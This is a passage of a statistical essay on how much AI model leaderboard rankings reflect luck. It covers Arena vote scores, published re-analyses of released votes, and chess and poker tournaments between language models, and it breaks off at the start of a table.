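Ranks in this part of the leaderboard also move a lot when scores barely change. In the week of 16–22 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 3 points and it dropped from 24th to 29th. Three of the five places it lost went to models that had just joined. The next week its score rose by 1 point and it climbed back to 27th, which IT之家 described as the clearest rise of any Chinese model on the overall list.

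Even the order of the top ten varied between copies of the data. IT之家's list for 16–22 November had Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth, while Arena's page dated 22 November reversed them, with one point between them.

Across the whole leaderboard, however, the votes separate most models. The 421 models form 88,410 pairs, and in roughly 95% of them the gap in scores is larger than its 95% margin. The lowest score, 953, is 573 points below Carbon's, so Carbon would win 96% of matches between the two. But a statistically significant gap can still be small. The 50th model, at 1471, is 55 points behind Carbon, which would win only about 58% of their matches, little more than the 56% for the better team in a typical baseball game.

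| Carbon's opponent, by rank | Score | Carbon's lead | Carbon's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1497 | 29 | 54% |
| 50th | 1471 | 55 | 58% |
| 100th | 1439 | 87 | 62% |
| 200th | 1374 | 152 | 71% |
| 421st | 953 | 573 | 96% |

A buyer could therefore reasonably choose the model in 50th place if it is much cheaper or better at the buyer's own tasks.

### How much of the spread in scores is luck?

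Published scores differ partly because the models differ and partly because of chance. If the errors are independent of the true strengths, the two parts add up:

variance of published scores = variance of true strengths + average error variance.

The first term can be calculated from the scores. Each model's error variance is (half-width / 1.96)². Dividing the average error variance by the variance of the scores gives the share of that variance due to chance.

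| Group, 9–15 November | Standard deviation of scores | Typical chance error | Share of variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 421 models | 121 points | 3.6 points | 0.1% |
| Top 50 | 13.1 points | 2.7 points | 4% |
| Ranks 4–12 | 4.3 points | 2.2 points | 26% |

Chance explains almost none of the differences in score across the whole leaderboard, which includes models from 2023 as well as the newest ones. Among ranks 4 to 12, chance accounts for about a quarter of the variance in scores because the scores are so close, even though the chance error is slightly smaller there than across the whole board.

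The last figure needs caution because the models in that group were chosen by their scores. In an extreme case, the nine models from 36th to 44th place all scored 1475 or 1474, so their scores have a variance of only 0.28, while their average error variance is 8.0. The same calculation would attribute almost 29 times the total variance to luck, which is impossible.

The calculation fails because errors and true strengths are no longer independent in a group selected this way. Some of the nine models have true strengths below 1475 and were lucky, while others have true strengths above it and were unlucky. Selecting models with equal scores hides these differences. The same effect applies more weakly to ranks 4 to 12, so their true strengths may well vary more than the remaining 74% of the variance suggests.

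Choosing a group without looking at the scores avoids this problem. Moonshot, for example, has eight models on the leaderboard, ranked between 20th and 137th. Their scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, and chance accounts for about 1% of the variance.

Selection by score also affects the top pair. Under the flat prior, a true score of 1527 is as plausible as one of 1500, yet very few models score that high. A very high score based on few votes is therefore more likely to include some good luck. One correction is to assume that true strengths follow a bell curve with the mean and variance estimated for the top 50. Each score then moves towards the mean of 1486, and scores with larger errors move further. Carbon drops from 1527 to about 1521 and Argon from 1520 to about 1519. Carbon's lead shrinks from 7 points to less than 3, and the chance that it is stronger falls from 89% to 69%.

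If the bell curve describes the whole board instead, the probability is 88%, because a score of 1527 is not unusual when the standard deviation is 121 points. The top 50 are a more relevant comparison for a new leading model, but they too were selected by score, and their scores do not follow a bell curve closely. The votes alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right. Anyone who expects a company's newer model to be better than its predecessor also has a reason to favour Carbon.

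Gemini 4 Neon, another new Google model, had an early score of 1518 on Arena's page of 18 November, 3 points behind Argon. IT之家's list for that week had it at 1513 ± 9, after 5,555 votes. The 5-point fall is well within the margin of error, so it is no evidence that new models generally start too high.

### Boards with fewer votes

Arena also ranks models on subsets of the votes, such as those on one kind of request. On one of these boards, Carbon scored 1564 ± 25 from 605 votes and Argon scored 1545 ± 12 from 2,927. Each model had about a seventh as many votes there as on the overall leaderboard, so its interval should be about √7, or 2.6, times as wide, which is close to what Arena reports.

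Carbon's lead on this board is 19 points, almost five times its 4-point lead on the overall board that week. But the 95% margin on the 19-point lead is ±28 points, and with a flat prior, the chance that Carbon is stronger is 91%. This makes the lead about as convincing as the 7-point lead on the overall board a week later.

Ranks further down are much less certain. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 53rd in this category with 572 votes, and its rank spread was 9–110. That covers 102 places, compared with 42 on the overall board.

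With many categories, a company can quote whichever one ranks its model highest. If a model were equally good in ten separate categories and had an interval of ±25 points in each, its highest score would be about 20 points above its true strength on average, because it would be the luckiest of ten results. A good result in one category is stronger evidence if someone named that category before seeing the scores.

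Having few votes is less of a problem when the models' scores are further apart. On Arena's web development board, people vote on websites that the models have built. In the week of 9–15 November, the top ten models on that board had about 49,000 votes in total, compared with 358,000 for the top ten on the text board. But the web scores spanned 134 points, from 1838 to 1704, while the text scores spanned 29. The leader on the web board would beat the tenth-placed model in about 68% of matches, compared with 54% on the text board. Chance accounts for about 2% of the variance among the ten web scores and 8% among the ten text scores, although both groups were selected by score.

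The order of the top two models on the web board was uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1838 ± 21 from 1,215 votes, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1815 ± 12 from 4,208. The 95% margin on Fable 5.2's 23-point lead was ±24, although IT之家 called the lead a clear advantage. One week later, when Fable 5.2 had 2,042 votes, its lead had shrunk to 5 points, and the chance that it was the stronger model had fallen from about 97% to 69%.

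## What re-analyses of released votes found

Arena has published several files of its votes, so outside researchers can recompute the rankings and test how firmly the votes support them.

### How far apart the models were

Lee also measured how small the margins between real models are. The main data, all from 2023, are Arena votes and human judgments from MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 multi-turn questions. Most of the MT-Bench judges were graduate students. Lee left out ties and kept the 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. In six of these pairs (17.6%), the margin was 0.10 or less, so the better model won at most 60% of the votes. At the median margin of those six, a test needs 506 votes to reach 90% power.

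| Source of the votes | Comparisons | Margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, chat | 34 pairs of models | 6 (17.6%) | 0.072 |
| MT-Bench, chat | 15 pairs of models | 3 (20%) | 0.037 |
| Pick-a-Pic, images | 5,016 pairs of models on single prompts | 710 (14.2%) | 0.045 |
| BigCodeArena, code that voters could run | 66 pairs of models | 27 (41%) | 0.049 |

These percentages are rough. The 95% Wilson interval is 8% to 34% for six of 34 and 7% to 45% for MT-Bench. Both intervals should be wider, because the pairs share models.

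The image and code figures of 14% and 41% have another weakness. They reflect luck as well as how close the models are, because Lee accepted comparisons with as few as ten votes. With exactly ten votes, two equal models would show a margin of 0.10 or less only 66% of the time, while a model that really wins 75% of its matches would appear that close to its rival 22% of the time.

Most of the well-sampled Arena pairs were easy to separate. At the median margin of 0.32, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, a lead of about 265 Elo points, and 26 votes were enough to detect the difference.

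The leading models of November 2026 were much closer together. If 24% of votes are ties, Lee's limit for a close pair, a margin of 0.10 in the decisive votes, corresponds to a lead of about 53 points on Arena's board. The top 50 models were within 55 points of one another in the week of 9–15 November, so nearly all of their 1,225 pairs would count as close. Separating even the first and tenth models, 29 points apart, would take almost 900 decisive votes in direct matches.

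Lee's example, a pair split 56–44 that needs about 731 votes, is therefore more typical of today's leaders than of the study's data. Lee puts the usual number of votes for one Arena pair at 500 or fewer. With 500 votes, a test would still detect a true 56–44 split about 77% of the time.

### Do curated questions separate models better?

Lee argues that curated questions make models easier to tell apart because the results vary less from one prompt to the next. For pairs of models in both data sets, the variance of the win rate between prompts was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and the median ratio of Arena's variance to MT-Bench's was about 1.5.

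Part of that difference comes from how the two projects collected votes. Almost every Arena prompt had only one vote on a given pair, so its win rate was either 0 or 1 and reflected the full variation between voters. MT-Bench questions had several votes each, and averaging them removes some of that variation. Adding back the variance within MT-Bench questions, 0.015, lowers the ratio to roughly 1.3.

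Random samples of 50 votes provide stronger evidence. In the median sample, the result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. But MT-Bench covered only six models, and wide gaps between them would have the same effect as better questions. Among the well-sampled pairs, though, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena.

### Choosing the prompts does not save many votes

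A platform might hope to save votes by concentrating on the prompts that best separate two models. Lee proved a limit on what this can achieve. Suppose prompts of type i make up a share w_i of all prompts and produce a margin δ_i. One vote on such a prompt carries information of about 2δ_i², so N_i votes on each type carry about

2 Σ N_i δ_i²

in total. If every type has the same margin δ, then B votes carry 2Bδ² however the platform divides them, and no division is better than another.

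Dividing votes unevenly is risky if the margins differ between types but nobody knows which types have the large ones. For example, a platform with 1,000 votes and two equally common types might put 800 votes on the first type and 200 on the second. If the models differ only on the second type, the platform has only 200 votes to detect the difference, instead of the 500 an even split would provide. In general, an uneven division does worst when the models differ only on the type with the fewest votes relative to how common it is.

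Lee's theorem turns this into a bound. Let μ = Σ w_i δ_i² be the average squared margin. For any division of B votes, the chance of a false alarm plus the worst-case chance of missing a difference of this size is at least

½ e^(−C·B·μ),

where C is a fixed constant. Dividing the votes in proportion to the shares w_i achieves the same rate, apart from the constant.

Dividing votes unevenly among prompt types can help when a few types account for most of the difference. Lee's two-stage method first tests every type with a few votes, then spends the rest on the most informative 10% to 30% of types. When Lee replayed the method on existing votes, it brought no average gain on Arena, where Lee had to group the prompts into broad types such as languages. On MT-Bench, it raised the average power from 6.7% to 8.1%.

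The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it cannot rule out a method that halves the number of votes. It also concerns a slightly different quantity from the one that determines a ranking, which is the plain average of the margins, Σ w_i δ_i. The theorem squares the margins, which removes their signs, so a model that is better than its rival at poems and equally worse at fixing bugs produces a large μ even if the two are level overall. A platform that favours certain prompts changes the plain average.

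### Finding the votes that decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal changes a ranking. They could not try every combination, because there are more than 10^194 ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to *Study*, an MIT News article about the research.

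Their algorithm uses a shortcut:

1. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and starts with the closest pair of models, one inside the top group and one outside.
2. It estimates how much the gap between the two would change if each vote were missing.
3. It removes the votes that do most to keep the two models in their current order.
4. It refits the model without those votes and reports a change only if the order really reverses.

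The most influential votes are usually upsets. At the best-fitting ratings, a model's actual wins equal its expected wins. Removing a loss leaves the actual wins unchanged but lowers the expected wins by p, the model's chance of winning that match according to the ratings. The model's rating must then rise by about 695p/n points, where n is its number of votes against well-matched opponents. So removing a loss to a much weaker model, where p is close to 1, raises the rating about twice as much as removing a loss to an equal, where p is 0.5.

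Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop. The final refit confirms every reported reversal, but the estimates in the second step can miss smaller sets of votes that would also cause one, so the true minimum may be lower than the number reported.

Removing two votes from a file of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the leader. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. Huang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which one led at first, but both removed votes were losses by the 0125 version, and removing a model's losses can only help it, so it must have moved up from second place. It had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, on requests about packaging Python code and about C++ projects for a student's CV.

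Other ranks were just as easy to change. Removing three votes swapped the fifth- and sixth-ranked models, and removing one swapped the tenth and eleventh.

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it judged the losing answer clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. That may be true of these two votes, but they can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are, because the algorithm searches for surprising results. Upsets can also happen without voter mistakes, since a model that beats a weak opponent 90% of the time still loses one match in ten.

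### What the removal of two votes proves

If two equal models play n matches, each typically wins about half the square root of n more or fewer than n/2. That is 120 votes for all 57,477, and 27 for a model with 3,000. Two votes are far fewer than either, so the GPT-4 versions were practically tied.

The table compares the number of matches removed with √n/2 for several of the data sets.

| Data | Matches | Removed to change the leader | Share removed | √n/2 |
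|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 120 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 166 |
| Arena text, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 112 |
| Arena questions about images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 86 |
| Arena web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 51 |
| Arena web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 78 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 8 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 29 |

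The last column overstates the chance error for any one competitor, who plays only some of the matches. The leads in web search and web development may therefore be firmer than they look here. Each of the 50 basketball teams played about 4,400 games on average, which gives a typical error of 33 wins, still more than the 17 games removed. On MT-Bench, each of the six models had about 1,100 votes and a typical error of 17, so a lead that takes 92 removals to reverse is unlikely to be luck. (The figure in MIT News is 83 of 2,575 votes, also about 3%.)

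The percentage removed is a poor measure of reliability. By that measure, tennis looks about 140 times as robust as basketball, yet chance could easily account for six matches. In direct matches without ties, the share that must be removed is about twice the winner's margin above 50%, whatever the number of matches. If a model wins 510 of 1,000 votes, removing 21 of its wins reverses the order. If it wins 51,000 of 100,000, that takes 2,001 removals. Both are about 2% of the votes, but the first lead is 0.6 standard errors and the second is 6.3.

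Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random, which is closer to ordinary chance error. The same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials with 1% of the Arena votes removed, and in 97 of 100 with 0.1% removed.

These results give an estimate of the lead's size. Removing a small random share f of the votes changes a lead by about √f times its standard error, or a tenth of a standard error when f is 1%. A leader that stays first in 77% of the trials with 1% removed is therefore ahead by about 0.07 standard errors. The trials with 0.1% removed imply about 0.06. With a flat prior, a lead this small gives only about a 53% probability that the leading GPT-4 version was really stronger.

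In the other data sets, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of the votes. This is weak evidence that the order is reliable, because a model leading by only a quarter of a standard error would stay first in about 99% of such trials. The chance that such a model is actually better than the runner-up is only about 60%.

### Removing votes when ranks allow for uncertainty

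Arena also published the best rank that each model's confidence interval allowed, so several models could share first place. Huang and colleagues found that removing 29 of the 57,477 votes moved another model into shared first place.

They conclude that confidence intervals do not remove the sensitivity. But the rule has a sharp cut-off, so a model just below it can cross with only a small change. Also, 29 votes is the typical chance error in the number of wins for a model with about 3,400 votes, so a careful choice of 29 votes can change such a model's score by about as much as ordinary luck does.

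The basketball result suggests that careless voters are not the main cause of the sensitivity. Basketball scores don't depend on votes, yet 17 of 109,892 games decided which team ranked first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams, like the best models, are very close in strength.

Huang and colleagues tested whether Arena's top rank was fragile because the leading models were so close. When they deleted every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 more matches instead of two. When they deleted the matches of the second- to fifth-placed models, it required removing 63. MT-Bench's ranking may also be sturdier because of a wider gap at the top. Huang and colleagues give more credit to its expert judges and carefully written questions, but the data can't be used to separate these explanations.

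### Rank ranges that allow for many comparisons

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) checked whether Arena's rank spreads are wide enough. They used the 45 models that had more than 2,000 matches each in a release of about 140,000 votes. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model with code adapted from Arena's package, then compared each model with the other 44.

For each model, one set of 44 tests identifies the rivals that are significantly stronger, and a second set identifies those that are significantly weaker. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of stronger rivals, and its worst is 45 minus the number of weaker ones. The chance of even one false finding in each set (the family-wise error rate) is at most 2.5%, so the range between the two ranks contains the model's true rank with a probability of at least 95%.

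Holm's procedure keeps the error rate within this limit. It sorts the 44 p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 2.5%/44, or 0.057%. If that test passes, the next p-value must be at most 2.5%/43, and so on until one fails. The threshold rises after each success because fewer rivals remain that could produce a false finding.

In the list Neuhof and Benjamini published, 23 of the 45 models have the same range as in Arena's, including all of the top ten, while 21 have a wider range and one has a narrower range.

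| Model | Rank by score | Arena's rank spread | Family-wise range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 14–24 | 11–24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 27–32 | 25–35 |
| Magistral Medium | 45 | 43–45 | 44–45 |

Most of the changes are small. The 21 wider ranges widened by 1.8 places on average, and the largest increase was five places, for Claude Sonnet 4. The two methods agree so often because Arena's overlap rule is already about as strict as a test at the 0.6% level. Holm's procedure starts with a stricter requirement than that but ends with an easier one. Nearly all of Magistral Medium's rivals were clearly stronger, so its last comparisons had to meet only the easier requirement, and its range narrowed.

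A wider range shows only that Arena's original spread lacked the 95% guarantee, not that it missed the true rank. This matters more when more models are effectively tied. If a model has nine equally strong rivals, the chance that Arena's rule wrongly separates it from at least one of them is at most about 5%. With 41 such rivals, roughly the number in the crowded middle of the November 2026 board, the limit rises to about 23%. The real chance is lower because the comparisons all share the error in the model's own score.

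Ties caused much greater problems for another common method, which recalculates the ranks in many bootstrap samples and uses the middle 95% as each model's range. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. The ranges from their own method contained the true ranks more than 98% of the time in both cases, so they were often wider than necessary.

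The 95% guarantee applies to each model's range separately, so as many as two or three of the 45 ranges could be wrong on average. It holds for a model chosen in advance, but not for one picked because of its high rank. A guarantee for all 45 ranges at once would require a correction across all 1,980 one-sided comparisons, which would make the ranges wider.

Neuhof and Benjamini also propose a range for a model's rank on a new kind of task, based on how its rank varied across earlier tasks. They did not calculate this range for Arena because one prompt can belong to several Arena categories. More votes would not necessarily narrow the range, because a model may really be better at some tasks than at others.

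### Where the studies agree and differ

The studies' methods can give opposite results on the same votes. If A beats B in 55 of 100 votes, reversing the order requires removing 11 of A's wins, or 11% of all votes, so the ranking easily passes the 1% standard that Huang and colleagues use. Yet the 95% interval for A's win probability includes 50%, so the votes do not show which model is stronger. If A instead wins 50,400 of 100,000 votes, removing 801 of its wins, or 0.8% of all votes, reverses the order, and the ranking fails the 1% standard. But the 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 50.7%, which is good evidence that A is slightly stronger.

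The confidence interval for the difference is therefore the right check on whether a lead could be luck, or a family-wise range when many models are involved. Lee's formula is useful earlier, for deciding how many votes to collect. Counting removals instead measures how few mistaken or dishonest votes could have decided the order.

All three studies found that rankings are least certain where models are close in strength. In Neuhof and Benjamini's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by 44 points and was the only model that could rank first. The next seven models were within 19 points of one another, and the votes did not determine their order.

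## Chess and poker tournaments between AI models

Results of games between models are partly luck, just as votes are, and the luck is much greater in poker than in chess.

### The chess knock-out of August 2025

Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models. According to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, Kaggle seeded the bracket from preliminary test matches. Each match in the tournament had up to four games.

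All four quarter-finals ended 4–0, as Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi k2, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini beat DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Opus, and Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. o3 then beat o4-mini in the semi-final and Grok 4 in the final, both 4–0, and so won all 12 of its games (Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*). Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

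Four sweeps in four quarter-finals are very unlikely when the models are closely matched. A match between two equal models ends 4–0 for either side one time in eight, so all four would be sweeps in only one tournament out of 4,096. Even if each favourite were 200 Elo points stronger than its opponent, the chance would be only 1.3%. Some of the gaps had little to do with strategy, though. Kimi k2 lost all four of its games within eight moves because in each one it failed four times in a row to name a legal move.

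### What a sweep proves

If a model wins each game with probability p and the games are independent, it wins all n games with probability pⁿ. A 95% confidence interval excludes any p for which such a sweep would happen less than 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is therefore

0.025^(1/n).

| Score | Lowest win probability in the interval | The same as an Elo lead | Win probability that gives this sweep half the time |
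|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 40% | −72 | 84% |
| 6–0 | 54% | +28 | 89% |
| 12–0 | 74% | +178 | 94% |
| 40–0 | 91% | +406 | 98% |

A 4–0 result is compatible with the winner being the weaker model by as much as 72 points. It takes six straight wins to rule out an even pair by this standard. (The Wilson interval would start at 51% after a 4–0, but it is an approximation, and four games are too few for it.)

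A sweep is better evidence of which model is stronger than of how large its lead is. If every win probability from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, a model that wins 4–0 has a 97% chance of being the stronger one, but its lead could be anything from a few rating points to several hundred.

o3's 12 wins put its average win probability against its three opponents at 74% or more. They do not put its chance against each opponent that high. Suppose Kimi k2 and o4-mini were so weak that o3 could not lose to them. The first eight wins would then be no evidence about Grok 4, and the comparison between the two finalists would rest on four games.

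If all eight models were equally strong, the chance that one of them would win all 12 of its games is 8 × (½)¹², or 0.2%. The factor of 8 is included because any of the models could have been the one to go unbeaten. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation of o3's record. Draws hardly affect these figures, since only one of the 28 games in the seven contests described above was drawn.

The assumption that the games are independent is more doubtful. Almost all of them began with the Sicilian defence, a popular answer to White's most common first move, according to The Spectator's *LLM chess*. Games that begin alike may repeatedly expose the same weakness, as Kimi k2's four forfeits did. If games within a contest had a correlation of, say, 0.2, four games would carry as much information as 2.5 independent ones. o3's 12 wins would then count as about 7.5, and the lower end of the interval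 would fall from 74% to roughly 61%.

### The bracket and the full ratings

The official ranking came from the all-play-all, whose leaderboard Kaggle's product manager Meg Risdal called the "rigorous benchmark", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

*Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (tontuftechies, 2025) describes two kinds of rating that Kaggle published. One came from a Bradley–Terry fit to the models' own games, and the other estimated the rating each model would have among human players. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives human-scale ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The bracket and the ratings agreed on the first two places, but they were probably not fully independent, because Google described the exhibition as a sample from the matches.

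If the human scale works like the ordinary Elo scale, a lead of 291 points means o3 beats Grok 4 in 84% of games. o3 would then win a four-game final 4–0 about half the time. It would win a four-game match, with one extra game to break a 2–2 tie, about 97% of the time. Even if all three of its opponents were as strong as Grok 4, it would win the title in about 91% of tournaments.

This knock-out was a fairly reliable test for first place, but only because o3 was so far ahead. The bracket did not establish an order among the four models that lost in the quarter-finals. On Kaggle's November 2026 list, three models were within 0.3 points of one another. In a four-game contest between two of them, each would be about equally likely to win.

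The organisers gave different figures for the number of games used for the ranking. Before the event, Google announced "over a hundred matches" between every pair of models. Afterwards, Kaggle reported "40+ matches per pairing" in a statement quoted by Chessdom, and 40 in a later technical description.

The number of games per pair matters for models that are close in strength. If only the eight exhibition models took part and they were well matched, 40 games per pair would be enough to reliably detect a lead of about 90 points, and 100 games a lead of about 56. Both figures would be somewhat larger if the models differed widely in strength. o3's lead over Grok 4 is clear with either number of games, leaving aside any error in the conversion to human ratings.

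### Nine models at the poker table

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and all players share up to five cards on the table. Players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Two players must bet before seeing their cards, and the larger of these forced bets is called the big blind. Poker players usually express win rates in big blinds per 100 hands, or bb/100. Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

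PokerBattle, an online event in 2025, put nine language models at tables with blinds of $10 and $20 in play money. Each model had $100,000 and played for five days. o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and Grok with $28,796, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Meta's Llama 4 lost everything. Each model played 3,799 hands, according to FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results*.

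o3's lead over Claude was $3,050, or about 152 big blinds. Over 3,799 hands that is 4 bb/100, close to a strong professional's whole win rate. But it is less than two players with 200 big blinds each could win or lose in a single hand.

Judging whether the lead could be luck requires the standard deviation of a single hand's result. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports on 44,852 hands that the poker program DeepStack played against 33 professionals in 2016. The 95% interval for its win rate in chips was ±22 big blinds per 100 hands, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand.

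With that figure, the standard error of one model's total after 3,799 hands is

24 × √3,799 ≈ 1,480 big blinds,

or about $29,600. For the difference between two models it is √2 times as large, about $41,800. o3's lead is therefore 0.07 standard errors, and on a flat prior the chance that o3 was the better player is about 53%.

The DeepStack games were heads-up, with only two players. With nine at the table, players fold more of their hands, so the typical result is smaller. Deep stacks have the opposite effect. tbreak's *AI Bots Played Poker for 5 Days. Here's Who Won* gives the starting stacks as $100,000, or 5,000 big blinds, while DeepStack's professional opponents could lose only a small fraction of that in one hand. A model's style also matters. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a poker benchmark for language models, links playing more hands to more variable results.

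The conclusion about first place doesn't depend on the exact standard deviation. Even at 8 big blinds, the lead would be only 0.2 standard errors. It would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.9 big blinds.

Other comparisons do depend on the standard deviation. Kimi K2 finished with $86,030, about $50,700 behind o3. If the standard deviation is 24, that gap is 1.2 standard errors, which luck could easily produce. If it is 8, the gap is 3.6 standard errors, which luck would very rarely produce.

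Detecting a true difference of 4 big blinds per 100 hands with 90% power would take about 7.6 million hands per model at the higher standard deviation and about 840,000 at the lower one. At PokerBattle's pace, playing that many hands would take 27 years and three years, respectively.

*Poker Arena*, a separate platform, ran longer than PokerBattle, which lasted fewer than 4,000 hands. Seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands each. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips overall but came first in only 14 sessions. If the models were equally good, each would average about seven first places. The chance that a particular model would reach 14 or more is then about 0.9%, and the chance that any of the seven would do so is about 6%. The result is fairly good evidence that the models differ, but another model would most likely have won any single session.

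Total profit also rewards a model for taking the most money from the weakest player. PokerBattle's top three together won $99,128, nearly the same amount as Llama 4 lost. Suppose model A beats model B by 5 bb/100 and model C by 50, while B beats C by 100. B then has the highest total, even though A beats both opponents.

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran until 2018, used two methods to name a winner in each game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, one counted total chips, and the other eliminated competitors one by one based on their losses. In the article's example, the elimination method removes competitor C and then gives the title to competitor A.

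### Kaggle's heads-up bracket

In February 2026 Kaggle added poker to Game Arena, again with both a knock-out tournament and a leaderboard. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a heads-up tournament for the top eight models on the poker leaderboard. The bracket began on 2 February, with the semi-finals on 3 February and the final on 4 February, when Kaggle also planned to release the full leaderboard. The programme ended with an exhibition chess match between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the top two models on the chess leaderboard.

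Choosing entrants from the leaderboard keeps weak models out, but the remaining models may be close in strength. The next table shows how often the better player would finish a heads-up contest with more chips, assuming a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand.

| Hands in the contest | True edge of 5 bb/100 | True edge of 20 bb/100 | True edge of 50 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 60% | 75% |
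| 10,000 | 58% | 80% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A model that is 20 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) better than each of its three opponents beats all three and wins the title 22% of the time if each contest lasts 1,000 hands, and 51% of the time if each lasts 10,000. A model with a professional's edge of 5 bb/100 needs about 620,000 hands to be ahead 95% of the time.

These figures are for raw chips from ordinary deals. Kaggle replays its deals with the seats swapped, which reduces the luck.

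### Duplicate deals

The poker platform Softmax also plays hands in duplicate pairs, dealing the same cards again after rotating the seats.

Suppose A gets two aces and wins 10 big blinds. When the hand is replayed, B gets the aces and wins 7, so A finishes 3 big blinds ahead. Each model held the aces once, so their value cancels out, and the 3 big blinds reflect the difference in how the two models played them, plus some luck.

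How much luck remains depends on how similar the two plays are. If A's results in the two hands have a correlation of −r, the average of the pair has a variance of

σ²(1 − r)/2,

where σ is the standard deviation of one hand. Two unrelated hands would give σ²/2. With r = 0.5, an illustrative value, duplicate deals halve the number of hands needed. If one play ends in an early fold and the other goes to a large pot on the last card, little cancels.

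A model must also not remember the first play when it meets the same cards again, or it would know what its opponent holds.

### AIVAT

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool that Burch and colleagues developed, removes luck by calculation, without replaying any hand. It requires a value function, which estimates how good each situation is for a player, and the probabilities with which at least one of the players, usually a poker program, chooses its actions.

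For every card and every random choice with known probabilities, AIVAT adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it.

Suppose one card is still to come, and it has a 20% chance of completing the player's hand. The value function rates the position at +50 big blinds if it does and −10 if it does not, so the average before the card is dealt is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = +2. AIVAT subtracts 48 from the player's result if the good card comes and adds 12 otherwise.

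Over many hands these corrections average 0.2 × (−48) + 0.8 × 12 = 0. They would average zero even if the estimates of +50 and −10 were badly wrong, because the probabilities are exact. A poor value function removes less luck but does not bias the result toward either player. This zero average is the core of Burch and colleagues' proof that AIVAT is unbiased. It also means that a player cannot improve its expected score by adapting to the method.

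The same correction works for a program's own random choices. A good poker program bluffs at random, say 30% of the time in some situation, and the timing of the bluffs can be lucky or unlucky for its opponent. AIVAT also replaces the program's private cards with an average over all the cards it could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each hand the same way.

The method works without knowledge of how the other player makes decisions, so it suits language models, whose probabilities for each action are usually unknown.

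The number of hands AIVAT saves depends on its value function. A crude function cut the standard deviation in play between two poker programs by about 68%, which gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. Burch and colleagues report that using DeepStack's own estimates in its match against professionals cut the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision takes 44 times fewer hands. The interval for DeepStack's overall win rate shrank from 49 ± 22 to 49 ± 4 bb/100, equivalent to needing about 30 times fewer hands.

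In two individual matches about as long as PokerBattle, the chip results did not show which player was better. Martin Sturc, one of the professionals who completed the full 3,000 hands, finished 51.5 ± 57.5 bb/100 ahead of DeepStack in chips, but after the corrections DeepStack was ahead by 7 ± 12. Dmitry Lesnoy's lead of 9 ± 75 became a deficit of 41 ± 14 after the corrections, which is clear evidence that DeepStack was the better player.

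DeepStack also played 28 freeze-outs, in which chips carry over from hand to hand until one player has none left, and won 14 of them. AIVAT, using a player's share of the chips to estimate its chance of winning, put DeepStack's true win probability at 59% ± 1.8%. Reaching that precision by counting wins would take about 2,900 freeze-outs.

### The GTO Wizard benchmark

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test language models against the poker program GTO Wizard AI. The program approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. Each model played 5,000 heads-up hands, and both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds.

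| Player | Chips won, bb/100 | Adjusted for luck, bb/100, with 95% interval |
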